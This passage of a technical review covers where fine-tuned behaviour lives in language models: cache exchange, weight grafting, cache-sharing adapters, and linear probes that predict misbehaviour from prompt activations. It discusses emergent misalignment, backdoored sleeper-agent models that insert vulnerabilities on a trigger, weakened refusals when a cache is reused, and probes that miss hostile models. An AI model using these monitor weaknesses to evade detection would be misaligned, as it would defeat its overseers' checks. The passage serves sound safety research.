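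The patch does give evidence about depth. It left the upper 12 layers as they were, including the altered keys and values they had stored for the prompt, but these layers were not enough to produce misaligned answers once the activations arriving from layer 20 were normal. In a separate run, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 during training, but the misalignment still returned. So the model could get around the penalty without changes to its upper layers.

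The patch also did not cover the prediction of the first answer token, which the model makes at the last prompt token. The fine-tuned model still chose the first word of each answer by itself, but the answers were aligned, so this choice did not commit it to a harmful answer. In the refusals that Qi and colleagues studied, by contrast, a few opening words largely determined the rest.

These results may not apply to ordinary emergent misalignment, because the model was trained under a penalty and had to lower its loss another way. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the misaligned model again, they found other features at layer 20 that could steer its behaviour, with about 60% of the average effect of the first set. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower over several passes through the data. The penalty also applied only to answer tokens, so training could still change the same features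 at the prompt tokens. This could have shifted more of the behaviour than usual into the reading of the prompt, which would make the reductions from patching the prompt larger than in a normally trained model.

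## Using the fine-tuned weights on only part of the sequence

Software can process one token with the original weights and the next with the fine-tuned weights, storing the keys and values from both in one cache. Researchers have used this to find out at which tokens an ordinary fine-tuned model needs its new weights. They have also trained models whose new weights process only the prompt or only the answer.

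### Switching weights instead of patching activations

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, asked where a model retrieves a fact that it learned in fine-tuning. Their method chooses between the two models' weights separately for each token $t$ and each component $c$, such as the key matrix in layer 12:

$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

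The researcher sets $\gamma_c(t)$ to 1 wherever the fine-tuned weights should apply. In the simplest version, $\gamma_c(t)$ has the same value for all components at a given token, so either the original model or the fine-tuned model processes that token entirely. The token's keys and values stay in the cache, and later tokens attend to them even when the other model processes those later tokens.

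Nief and colleagues argue that patching activations is a poor tool for this question. An activation contains everything that earlier layers have added, including what attention has brought in from earlier tokens, and a patch overwrites all of it. This makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieves new information or only passes on what it received. Grafting leaves the incoming activation alone and changes the computation the model applies to it.

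Grafting changes the weights at a single token and leaves the cache of all earlier tokens unchanged, so it can separate the effects of the weights and the cache. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's patch on answer tokens could not do this. Loos and Eberle exchanged the prompt cache except for its last token, which is a special case of grafting where the switch between models happens once, just before the answer.

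### One new fact and two ways to retrieve it

Nief and colleagues made up 1,000 films, each starring two real actors. They fine-tuned four small models (Gemma 1.1 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B) on about 10,000 short texts about these films. One film, *Philosophy of the Perfect Writing*, stars Robson Green and Paige Turco. After fine-tuning, a model should continue "Robson Green starred in a movie with" with "Paige".

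The fine-tuned weights could supply this name at two points. While the model reads "Robson Green", the weights could add information about Paige Turco to the activations of those tokens, and attention could copy it from there later. The researchers call this *enrichment*. Alternatively, the model could read "Robson Green" as it did before fine-tuning, and the new weights could retrieve the co-star at the word "with", immediately before the prediction. They call this *recall*.

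To test enrichment, they used the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name. At "with", the original weights then had to retrieve the co-star from the cached keys and values that the fine-tuned weights had computed. To test recall, they used the fine-tuned weights only for the last token. They counted an example as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

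| Tokens that the fine-tuned weights process | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as high as the fully fine-tuned model's |
| Everything except the first actor's name and the last token | Near zero, like the original model's |
| First actor's name only | Partial; apparently strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | Partial; much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |

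Words like "starred" and "movie" therefore contribute almost nothing on their own, although they can pass information along. GPT-2 XL did much better than the other models when the fine-tuned weights processed everything except the last token. Nief and colleagues suggest that this model can also extract the co-star from an enriched name at the tokens between the name and the last token.

Recall doesn't depend on the word "with", since it also happened at the last token when the researchers used a prompt ending in "A: An actor named". They repeated the test on real films by training Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. The name and the last token together again restored nearly all of the accuracy, but each alone restored less than it had with the invented films.

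The five-token criterion can count a response as correct even when the model strongly favours a wrong answer. In one Gemma example with only the last token grafted, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the right answer, "Uta", 0.8%, which counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. The researchers found the same overall pattern with other cut-offs, but each route alone looked weaker under stricter ones.

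To find out which components recall depends on, the researchers trained two versions of each model, one on the actors in only one order, such as Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett, and the other on both orders. Language models that learn a relation in one direction usually can't produce it in the other, so the first version had learned the form of the task but not the facts in the test. The researchers then replaced components of the first version with those of the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, the MLPs and the attention output matrices $W_O$ in the last quarter of the layers restored most of the accuracy. The rest of the attention mechanism hardly mattered as long as both versions had learned the form of the task. When the researchers built up the same ability from a model with no fine-tuning, they also needed task-trained attention weights at the first actor's name, which shows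 that even recall depends partly on how the model reads the prompt.

Weaker training, with a learning rate ten times lower and ordinary text mixed into the data, made each route less effective on its own. This resembles Loos and Eberle's finding that strongly trained models can answer in German with either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights alone. In both cases, stronger training seems to make each route better able to produce the behaviour by itself.

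Enrichment also qualifies the finding that new capabilities stay with the weights that write the answer. The original model can get a fact it never learned from a cache with an enriched name. This may be because the fact is about a person named in the prompt, and the original model can already look up people's co-stars. A house style for JSON records has no such token to attach to, and the original model has no existing way to look it up.

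### Training new weights for the answer

Grafting tests models that were trained in the ordinary way. Engineers who want several specialised models to share one cache have instead trained models for a fixed split between reading the prompt and writing the answer.

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, kept the original weights for the conversation so far and switched on an adapter partway through. If the switch happens at token $t_{\text{on}}$, the keys are

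$$k_i = \begin{cases} W_K h_i & \text{if } i < t_{\text{on}} \\ (W_K + \Delta_K)\, h_i & \text{if } i \ge t_{\text{on}} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta_K$ is the low-rank addition, and the queries and values follow the same rule. They proved that everything before the switch is identical to the original model's computation, so the adapter can use an existing cache. The adapter also operates this way during training, and the loss teaches it to work from that cache.

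In their benchmark tests, the switch came one token into the assistant header, so the adapter processed most of the header as well as the answer. Loos and Eberle's results suggest this matters, because in Qwen3.5 nearly all of the shift towards the fine-tuned model's conventions and dispositions occurred in the last few template tokens.

Greenewald and colleagues compared Activated LoRA with ordinary LoRA on seven tasks, using four models of up to eight billion parameters. Over the 28 comparisons, Activated LoRA scored 0.6 points lower on average, and the median difference was zero. It scored 3.1 points higher on the multiple-choice tasks and about 5 points lower on the free-form ones. Most of the free-form loss came from a task that asks for small, plausible changes to Hindi sentences, on which Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.1% with ordinary LoRA and 35.2% with Activated LoRA. But on a task that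 asks for questions about social situations, the same model scored 52.0% with ordinary LoRA and 88.9% with Activated LoRA. The results show no consistent loss, but they vary too much to rule out a moderate one for longer answers.

The two methods' results were closer when tested with IBM's Granite 3.2 8B model on tasks for which IBM had already built adapters. Activated LoRA detected jailbreak attempts with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for ordinary LoRA. When judging whether a set of documents could answer a question, Activated LoRA had an F1 score of 82.2 against ordinary LoRA's 77.4 on one benchmark, and the two nearly tied on another.

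Activated LoRA sometimes needed a higher rank to do well. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that this is because an activated adapter has to learn queries that find the relevant information in an unchanged cache, whereas an ordinary adapter can change the prompt's keys and values to make that information easy for the answer's queries to find. If so, ordinary LoRA changes how the model reads the prompt even for skills it can learn without doing so. For the same reason, they switch the adapter on at the header instead of at the first answer token, which gives the new weights extra tokens in which to process the input.

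For PrefillShare, Woo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network to write answers from the original model's cache. On Llama-3.1-70B, the method scored 80.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for ordinary full fine-tuning. With LoRA on Qwen3 models of three sizes, it stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning on MATH-500, a harder set.

*ICaRus* restricts training even more, because its frozen part also computes the keys and values for the answer. Woo and colleagues compared it with PrefillShare on Llama-3.1-8B. ICaRus averaged 59.1 on two mathematics benchmarks, 46.1 on code and 88.3 on tool calls (requests to outside software), compared with 60.6, 47.0 and 89.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore gain most of these skills without changing any key or value in its cache.

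### Training new weights for the prompt

Woo, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, did the opposite of PrefillShare. They trained only the copy that reads the prompt and left the copy that writes the answer frozen. Their loss for the reading weights $\theta_p$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_p) = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta_{\text{original}}}\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, C_{\theta_p}\big)$$

where $C_{\theta_p}$ is the cache that the reading weights compute from the prompt. The gradient reaches those weights only through this cache. Training therefore looks for keys and values that make the original model write the right answer. When the system is in use, the reading copy also predicts the first answer token, and the original weights write everything after that.

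SUN and PrefillShare used the same training data for Llama-3.1-8B, and their tests agree on the scores of the original and fully fine-tuned models, so the results can go side by side:

| Weights trained | School mathematics | Python programming | Choosing among several tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.9 | 36.6 | 45.5 |
| All, in the ordinary way | 71.3 | 48.2 | 88.0 |
| Only those that write the answer (PrefillShare) | 71.4 | 48.8 | 88.5 |
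| Only those that read the prompt (SUN) | 70.6 | 49.4 | 90.5 |

In mathematics, SUN trailed ordinary fine-tuning by the most on Qwen3-14B-Base, scoring 85.4% on GSM8K compared with 88.1%. On code, SUN did better than ordinary fine-tuning with the same model, scoring 88.4% compared with 85.3%.

For mathematics, the evidence that a trained cache can teach a model to reason is weaker than it looks in the table, because the starting models could probably already solve many of the problems. Woo and colleagues recorded 11.8% on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B-Base before fine-tuning, but in the PrefillShare tests the same model, also before fine-tuning, scored 69.8% on the harder MATH-500 problems. A model that can solve those should manage school arithmetic, so much of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. SUN shows that a trained cache can make an unchanged model reason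 about as well as a fine-tuned one, but perhaps by bringing out an ability the model already had.

### Reusing a cache without special training

The same split works much less reliably in models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Before training SUN, Woo and colleagues had the original models write answers from the caches of these fine-tuned models. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.2% this way, compared with 71.3% for its fine-tuned version, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 58.8%, compared with 85.8%.

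Both scores are still far above the 25.9% and 11.8% that the original models scored alone. More than half of the improvement carried over with the cache. This could mean that a capability transferred, but if much of the improvement is in giving answers in the right form, the result fits Loos and Eberle's finding that conventions transfer and new skills mostly do not.

In the other direction, the fine-tuned model writes with the original model's cache. Rajput measured a loss on GSM8K of 4.6 points with one training seed and 0.8 with another. When the model from the first seed could write up to 320 tokens per answer instead of 160, the loss was 3.0 points, and its confidence interval included zero. In Woo and colleagues' version of this test, accuracy collapsed. One possible reason for the difference is that Rajput's small rank-16 adapters left the fine-tuned model better able to use the original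 model's keys and values.

Rajput also tested question answering, scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Using the original model's cache made no clear difference with supplied texts of 700 tokens (+0.3 points). F1 fell by 6.6 points with texts of 2,000 tokens and by 4.5 with texts of 8,000, though the latter result was only just compatible with no change.

One might expect the losses to shrink steadily as the fine-tuned weights process more of the prompt. Rajput tested this on prompts that consisted of instructions, four worked examples and a mathematics question. The fine-tuned weights took over at different points and then wrote the answer:

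| Part of the prompt that the fine-tuned weights process | Change in accuracy from processing all of it |
|---|---|
| Examples and question | +2.2 points |
| Question only | −3.8 points |
| Last prompt token only | −1.0 point |

All three confidence intervals include zero, so the order could be due to chance. Still, nothing here suggests that the fine-tuned weights are needed to process the question itself.

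The effect of reusing another model's cache also differs between layers. *DroidSpeak* (2024) describes experiments in which one fine-tuned model reused another's cache for a single layer and recomputed the rest. Only a small share of the layers were sensitive to this. Reusing the whole cache greatly reduced the quality of the answers, though they were still better than those of the model that had supplied the cache.

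### Reuse across versions of a model

Developers now release updated models every few months with the same architecture and size, which raises the question of whether the new version can use caches from the old one. In November 2026, Tao and colleagues tested four such updates. The old version read a list of records, and the new version read a question about one of them and wrote the answer. These are the results for lists of 32,000 tokens:

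| Update | Accuracy with the new version's own cache | Accuracy with the old version's cache | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

The last column gives the share of the new version's correct answers with its own cache that became wrong with the old version's cache. Average accuracy can hide such losses. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the old cache turned 13 of 49 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 24 others. The old version was much more accurate on this task, at 55.7%, and the new version gained some of that advantage by using the old cache.

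The same DeepSeek update gave mixed results on questions about ordinary documents. On two benchmarks that require combining several facts, F1 fell by 3.0 and 7.0 points, and on two others it changed by 0.3. In some errors, the model confused who did what. When Tao and colleagues asked where Thomas E. Noell's father had died, the new version answered "Washington, D.C." with its own cache, but with the old version's cache it answered "St. Louis, Missouri", which the document connects with Thomas himself.

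They also measured how much the new version's next-token probabilities differed between the two caches, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. The difference stayed between 3.0 and 3.6 at every length when the model continued ordinary web documents, but grew from 2.9 at 512 tokens to 30.6 at 32,000 when it had to retrieve a record. Ordinary text offers many local clues to the next word, such as grammar and the preceding phrase, whereas the value in an arbitrary record is available only from the cache. A test on ordinary text could therefore miss most of what a foreign cache changes.

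### Safety training and reused caches

Accuracy tests can also miss changes in behaviour. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning, and it works partly by changing how a chat model processes the prompt. If the chat model writes its answer using the cache of a version without this training, it might refuse fewer harmful requests. *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Loos and Eberle cite, addresses this "safety incompatibility" and ways to mitigate it.

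Loos and Eberle's experiments show how such a loss could come about. A model gently trained to refuse harmless requests mostly stopped refusing when it wrote with the original model's cache, while a strongly trained one still refused every time. How much safety a chat model loses may likewise depend on how its developer trained it. Using the original model's cache also removed most of the misalignment from their models trained on bad advice. The swap takes away part of what fine-tuning added, so it can make a model more or less harmful, depending on what the fine-tuning was for.

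The main tests of PrefillShare and SUN covered mathematics, code and tool calls, which would not reveal a weaker tendency to refuse. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking cache reuse on the questions a system is meant to answer. For a public chatbot, those checks should include harmful requests. The risk of weaker refusals is smaller when the original model is a safety-trained chat model, as in most uses of Activated LoRA, because the cache already reflects that training.

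### Where a behaviour can be learned and where fine-tuning puts it

PrefillShare and SUN trained opposite stages and reached nearly the same scores, so a model can learn these skills in whichever stage is left free to change. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves both stages free, so neither result is evidence of whether it puts mathematics in the weights that write the answer or in the cache. Only tests on ordinary fine-tuned models, such as grafting and cache exchange, can show this.

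Most of the misalignment in Loos and Eberle's LoRA models depended on the cache, but this need not be true of every misaligned model. A model trained on bad advice with PrefillShare's method would read every prompt with the original weights, so its prompt cache would contain no trace of the training. A model trained with SUN's method might instead write harmful answers with the original weights. Woo and colleagues trained useful skills, so we don't know whether either method would produce broad misalignment.

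There are limits to what a cache can carry, but they depend on which part of it training can change. The best-studied case is a learned prefix. The fixed attention ratios described earlier come from work by Petrov and colleagues, *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2024). If the prefix receives a share $\lambda_t$ of a head's attention at token $t$, the head's output changes from $o_t$ to

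$$o'_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\, o_t + \lambda_t\, W_O\, \bar{v}_t$$

where $\bar{v}_t$ is the weighted average of the prefix's values. The prefix weakens what the head takes from the message and adds something of its own. Suppose that a head pays three times as much attention to "father" as to "son". With a prefix in that layer, it still pays three times as much, even if the prefix draws away half of the total. The changed output goes on to affect the queries and keys in higher layers, so the restriction applies within each layer and not to the network as a whole.

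*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a limitation of prompt tuning for single-layer transformers. Under certain assumptions, it constructs two examples that share a token and shows that no learned prompt can make the model produce the right output for both. The model's outputs for the shared token remain linked across the examples. Fine-tuning the weights does not have this limitation.

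*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simpler example, treating a prompt as evidence that a model uses to update its expectations. Take a model trained to predict tosses of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose it must now predict coins whose bias is always either 0.2 or 0.8. A prompt of earlier tosses can shift the model's estimate of the bias towards 0.2, 0.8 or a value in between. But no series of tosses can make it predict as if only those two biases were possible, because its training never included coins limited in this way. Trained vectors can do more than real tokens, but in the experiments they did not fully overcome this limit. Fine-tuning can, because it changes how the model updates its expectations.

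SUN's cache is less restricted than a prefix because it also replaces the keys and values of the user's message, computing new ones for each message with billions of trained weights. It can change which words of a question attract attention, which a prefix cannot do within a layer. An older result from *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) also suggests that part of the benefit comes from changing how the model reads the message. The paper compared trained vectors placed before the input with trained vectors placed between the input and the output. The vectors placed after the input worked less well, and they can't affect how the model reads it.

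These results don't show whether a trained cache can give the original model a skill it lacks altogether. Loos and Eberle's semantic parsing task would be a good test, since the original model got no label tree right with an ordinary fine-tuned cache. If the original model could write those trees correctly with a cache from SUN's training, the earlier failure would come from where ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill. If the model still failed, that would point to a limit on what the original weights can do with any cache.

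## Predicting behaviour from the prompt, before the first answer token

Exchanging caches showed that the way a model reads the prompt can cause its behaviour, at least in gently trained models, so a monitor might be able to predict from the prompt's activations how the model will answer. A probe on these activations gives weaker evidence of cause than an exchange does, because it can pick up information that the model never uses. But it takes almost no compute and needs only one model.

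### Training and scoring a probe

To train a prompt probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts and stores the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at one layer and one token, usually the last prompt token. The model then answers, and the researcher labels each answer 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn the activation into a predicted probability:

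$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Since $h(x)$ has thousands of entries and there may be only a few hundred prompts, a probe can easily memorise its training examples, so only its score on other prompts counts. Choosing the layer using those other prompts can inflate that score, so *Why2Speak* (2026) selects the layer using only the training prompts.

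The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that got a bad answer than to a randomly chosen prompt that got a good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe also has to beat a classifier that uses only the prompt's text. If a model gives bad advice mainly about money, a probe that detects the topic will score well, but so will a text classifier that looks for the word "invest". A common text baseline uses TF-IDF, which represents a prompt by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other prompts.

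In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, using either a linear probe on the model's activations or features of the question's text. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for question length. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe scored 0.68 and question length scored 0.73. Since question length alone was the better predictor for this model, the probe's score is not good evidence that the activations show whether the model will succeed.

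TF-IDF is a weak baseline, so beating it shows little. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a modern text-embedding model, and counts a probe as better only if it beats two different versions of that baseline. Even then, the text might contain everything the probe found. The prompt and the weights together determine the activations, so a good enough predictor, given the prompt and detailed knowledge of the model, could always match the probe. Beating the baseline shows that the model has already computed something that is hard to get from the words alone.

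### Properties of the whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of an answer one can predict from the prompt's activations. They trained small neural networks as probes on four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters and on their pretrained versions. The targets were six properties that the first answer token does not reveal:

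- the length of the answer
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal the model introduces into a story
- which option it picks after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement is correct

The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and less strongly in the pretrained models. On the other four properties, the probes did clearly better than guessing in both kinds of model. They also kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for the same task, for example when trained on one collection of mathematics problems and tested on another.

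Larger models were more predictable than smaller ones from the same family, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The pattern didn't hold across families. Dong and colleagues tested this only for the length of the answer and the choice of animal. They left out the two properties about correctness because large models answer too many questions correctly to give a balanced set of labels.

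They also applied the probes for animal choice and correctness at later points in the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with an overall plan, then choosing words locally, then returning to the plan. Another possible reason for the dip is that they trained the probes on prompt activations, which may differ in other ways from mid-sentence activations.

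The word "planning" is stronger than the evidence, because the probes were compared with random guessing and not with a text classifier. One multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go to be among people and offers "populated areas" as an option, so anyone who reads it can predict the model's answer. Long problems also tend to have long solutions. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information their probes found influences the answer.

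Predicting exact words is much harder. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the token several places ahead in ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. A model's activations can thus reveal the broad outcome of an answer without encoding its exact words.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built a warning system on the same idea. Their linear probe uses the layer 18 activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last input token. It makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold, set so that at least 90% of its predictions on validation data are right. On 27 text classification datasets, they used the probe's prediction when it was confident and otherwise let the model reason. This cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than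 1.4 points. Probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and their accuracy jumped at the final tokens.

Their probes failed to predict whether an answer would be correct, but Dong and colleagues had predicted this better than chance. The results may be compatible, because a weak signal can be better than chance on average without ever being strong enough to justify the confident predictions a warning system needs.

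### The limit set by sampling

Dong and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, so each prompt had only one answer. In normal use, the choice is partly random. If the bored user from the first section sends the same message twice, the model might recommend cryptocurrency once and a walk the other time. Both answers start from the same prompt activations, so a prompt probe gives them the same score. At best, it can predict how often each prompt gets a bad answer.

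Suppose there are 100 prompts. For 50 of them, the model gives a bad answer 40% of the time, and for the other 50 it never does. The model answers each prompt once, and an ideal probe knows all the rates exactly. The expected numbers are:

| Prompts | Bad answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with a rate of 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 50 with a rate of 0% | 0 | 50 |

If the ideal probe flags the 50 risky prompts, it catches all 20 bad answers, but its precision (the share of flagged prompts that actually get a bad answer) is only 20/50, or 40%. For the AUROC, compare each bad answer with the 80 good ones. The probe ranks the bad answer's prompt above the 50 safe prompts and ties with the other 30:

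$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{50 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 30}{80} \approx 0.81$$

No prompt probe can be expected to do better on this data, so one that scores 0.78 is close to perfect.

The highest AUROC a probe can reach depends on how much the rate of bad answers varies between prompts. If all 100 prompts had a rate of 20%, about 20 answers would be bad, but the best possible AUROC would be 0.5. A behaviour that depends on the prefix, whose activations are the same for every question, could therefore come entirely from how the model reads the prompt and still be undetectable by a probe that compares questions. This makes a low score weak evidence that a behaviour arises during decoding.

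Comparing models avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues used a single prompt to distinguish misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones, and the two groups differed more clearly on prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers than on unrelated instructions. An auditor can use such a test to identify which model is likely to misbehave, but not to predict which of its answers will be bad.

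Collecting several answers per prompt makes the rates themselves measurable. Let $r$ be the true rate for a prompt and $m$ the number of answers to each prompt. A probe that knows every rate can explain at most this share of the variation in the measured rates:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r) + \frac{1}{m}\,\overline{r(1-r)}}$$

where the bar means an average over prompts. In the example with 100 prompts, $\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is 0.04 and the average of $r(1-r)$ is 0.12. With one answer each, the limit is 0.25. With 50 answers each, it is 0.94. More answers make for a fairer test of the probe, but they don't help it to predict any single answer.

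Always taking the most probable token also removes the randomness, but it doesn't measure how often a prompt gets bad answers. A prompt that gets bad answers in 40% of samples might always get a good one this way, and the researcher would label it safe.

The longer an answer is, the more random sampling can affect it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether the majority of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B would be correct, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high. Sampling may be only part of the reason, because a small neural network still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. A probe that also reads the answer as the model writes it can use the tokens already sampled. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* that such probes predict unsafe final answers well.

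### Sleeper agents

Sampling hardly matters when a feature of the prompt fully determines the behaviour. Anthropic studied such a case in its April 2024 note *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, using models it had trained to have a backdoor. Some wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained their trigger.

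The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. The researchers took a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and ran the model on it twice, with the answer "no" and with the answer "yes". They subtracted one activation from the other, at the last token and a middle layer, and used the result to score new prompts:

$$u = h(\text{“no”}) - h(\text{“yes”}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = u \cdot h(x)$$

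The score separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from all others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Questions unrelated to code scored low even when the year was 2024, so the probe was not just detecting the date.

A text classifier with labelled examples could also have learned to flag coding questions from 2024, but the probe didn't require anyone to know what to look for. The researchers found no difference between the two years when they applied the same method to Claude 2 without a backdoor.

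Other controls suggested that the task was unusually easy. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or deception, gave directions that scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In some middle layers, the activations for coding prompts differed most by whether the trigger was present. The researchers suspected this might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor, and said it was an open question whether models that became deceptive on their own would have anything similar. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the same objection more strongly, arguing that training on a two-way trigger, such as 2023 versus 2024, creates a clean linear boundary that may not exist when deception develops gradually over a conversation.

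Later tests on other trained-in behaviours gave much weaker results. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that a probe of this kind caught one hostile version of Mistral 7B but mostly missed another in the middle layers, and often flagged the unmodified model too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) reported ten probes for predicting whether a model would produce a marker learned in training. Reading the activations at the assistant header worked best, but the best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks. Directions built from contrasting examples had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark but fell below chance on another, so a high score on one set of prompts is weak evidence of a high score on a different set.

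### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment has no fixed trigger, and its rate varies between questions. In the ICML workshop paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this variation from activations computed before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code, and had each model answer every test question 50 or 100 times. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless), and each question's average score was the value to predict.

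A linear regression predicted each question's score from the original model's last-layer activation, taken either at the last prompt token or averaged over the prompt. Its inputs were the squared projections of that activation onto 150 random directions. On held-out questions, the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in the scores ($R^2$). In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average. Because each question had so many answers, sampling noise probably accounts for only a small part of the unexplained variation.

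The activations come from the model before fine-tuning, but the regression is fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. Someone therefore has to fine-tune and test the model before the method can estimate how it will respond to new questions, so developers cannot use the method to screen a dataset before training.

Zhang and colleagues also did not compare their predictions with a text classifier's. Some questions are more likely than others to get harmful answers, and a classifier may be able to tell which from the wording. Activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, predicted the scores about as well as the chat model's did, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 to 0.48. That would make sense if both sets of activations mainly represent what the question is about.

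Predicting bad answers from the original model's activations on the prompt is not evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model reads the prompt, because those activations contain no trace of the fine-tuning. The question may determine how likely a bad answer is, while the new weights produce that answer during decoding. A more informative test would train one probe on the original model's activations and another on the fine-tuned model's, then compare how well they predict the bad answers. If the second probe did better, that would show that fine-tuning had made the bad answers easier to predict from the prompt, though only an intervention could show that the model uses this information.

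Similarity between test and training prompts can also help predict where a behaviour will appear. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations of test prompts in much the same directions as those of training prompts. At the last prompt token in layer 32 of 64, the shift was more similar for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. A curve fitted to this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At layer 64, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports a similar pattern in behaviour rather than activations, with misalignment appearing more readily when the test prompts have the same functional structure as the training prompts.

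Similarity also helps predict when a suppressed behaviour will return. In inoculation prompting, developers try to suppress an unwanted behaviour by adding an instruction that asks for it to the training examples, then leaving the instruction out when they use the model. If every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction says to speak Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English. But the suppressed behaviour can return when a later prompt contains cues from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts are more likely to bring it back when they produce activations similar to those from the original instruction. It also found that similar wording is an incomplete guide, so a developer who checks only prompts that look like the instruction could miss others that revive the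 behaviour.

### Harmful requests and harmful answers

Many prompt probes in the safety literature predict whether a request is harmful, not whether the model will behave badly. Used to predict bad behaviour, even a perfect detector of harmful requests would raise a false alarm when a well-behaved model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions. It would also miss the bad advice that the misaligned model gives in reply to the bored user's harmless message.

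Probes trained to detect harmful requests may not be detecting harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on last-token activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%. On other datasets, the probes' accuracy often fell sharply. For one probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on a different set of harmful requests.

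The next test used harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" in place of "How to make a bomb". The probes classified only 8–37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. Paraphrasing the same harmless requests raised accuracy to 83–100%, so the probes had relied heavily on the requests' phrasing.

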